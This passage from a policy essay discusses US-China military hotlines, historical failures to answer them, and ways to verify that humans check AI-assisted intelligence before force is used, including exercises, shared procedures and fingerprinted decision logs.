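The strongest case for a line to Beijing is that Washington would have needed it if nobody had reread the report. Americans would have boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, and China would have needed to hear quickly that the boarding was an error and that no other ships were at risk. To be believed, Washington might have had to admit that a chatbot had misread the cargo. That admission would have been embarrassing and would have shown China how to mislead American analysts in future.

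### Calls that nobody answered

A hotline helps only if someone with authority answers it. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held all 24 of them for 11 days. After the collision, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials.

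The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Contact can also stop for political reasons when there is no emergency. In November 2024, days after Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, China's defence minister declined to meet the American defence secretary (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

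Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, doubts the value of the existing military line. She argues that junior Chinese officers cannot speak for themselves and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A suspect cargo ship could well reach port in that time.

Chinese officials distrust such arrangements partly because they have long suspected that safer encounters would encourage the United States to send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast. Refusing a call also lets them show displeasure with few immediate consequences.

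Other countries have also left hotlines unused. On 9 March 2022, Indian forces accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two armies have a hotline, but India did not use it, and did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

A refusal would be less likely if the person who answers had less to decide. The two governments could agree in advance on a few standard messages, such as "we have received your warning and are investigating" or "our forces have no orders to attack". A duty officer in Beijing could then send one without waiting for the leadership to write a reply. China would have to authorise that officer beforehand, and Freeman's account suggests that this authorisation would be hard to get.

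### Promises that nobody can verify

The main objection to any agreement on human checks is that neither side can see whether the other complies. A state can observe how far away a rival's drone boat is, but not whether an analyst has read a manifest. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

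Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, accepts that the September measures include no enforcement or verification. She concludes that they are not arms control and are better judged as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. By that standard, an agreement can be worthwhile even if a determined government could cheat.

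The prisoner's dilemma also describes checks on intelligence poorly, because a state that checks its reports protects itself. Suppose the United States and China each produce ten false reports a year that would lead to force against the other, and a careful check stops nine out of ten. There will be 20 wrongful actions a year if neither country checks, 11 if only one does, and two if both do. A country that checks avoids nine conflicts it never wanted, whether or not its rival checks.

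That argument fails when a check gives the enemy time to win, so governments should first agree to checks on actions that can wait, because they have little to gain by cheating on those.

States could also tell each other what human checks they require before military action. The US Navy might tell China that before it boards any Chinese ship over suspected cargo, a named officer must read the original documents. Such a rule would still apply if the software changed, and sharing it would not reveal the documents or the model. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told Feng that cooperation "need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data". A state might not follow its written procedure. But officers on both sides could cite their procedures when a superior wanted to skip a check, and each government would have specific questions to ask the other after an incident.

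Joint exercises would test how quickly states can get answers from each other, which written agreements cannot show. In a tabletop exercise, American and Chinese officers might receive an invented report that a ship is carrying weapons parts and have to contact each other before a deadline. Organisers could record how long it took to get a useful answer and who had to approve it. If the Chinese side needed two days, both governments would know that a six-hour waiting period before a boarding was too short for a call to produce an answer. Officers might respond faster in an exercise than in a crisis, so the recorded time would be closer to a minimum than an average.

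A government can also act alone and invite the other to follow. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both sides removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its part. A unilateral statement on checking intelligence would be harder to assess, because observers can detect the removal of missiles more easily than the addition of analysts.

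Reports of a state's own errors may be more convincing than promises, because they are embarrassing to make. If Washington had privately told Beijing in the spring of 2026 that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake, and explained what it had changed since, China would have had some evidence that a check existed. Instead, as far as the public record shows, the news came from CNN. Governments will hesitate to make such reports while the other side can use them for propaganda or to learn how to cause the next error. An agreement could limit each report to what happened, who caught the error and what the military changed, and leave out the AI model and the sources.

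Some technical verification is also possible. In 2013, the researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces record the evidence and the human decision behind each use of an unmanned weapon, then calculate a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but reveals nothing about its contents. A state would immediately deposit the code with an international body and keep the record secret. After a disputed attack, the state could release the record, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered it.

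The same method could work for a boarding. The file would show when the officer opened the manifest and when the officer approved the operation. If the officer approved it four seconds after opening the manifest, or if nobody had opened the manifest at all, the other government would know that little or no checking had taken place. The file would not prove that the officer had understood the manifest, and the government that made the file would still choose what to record.
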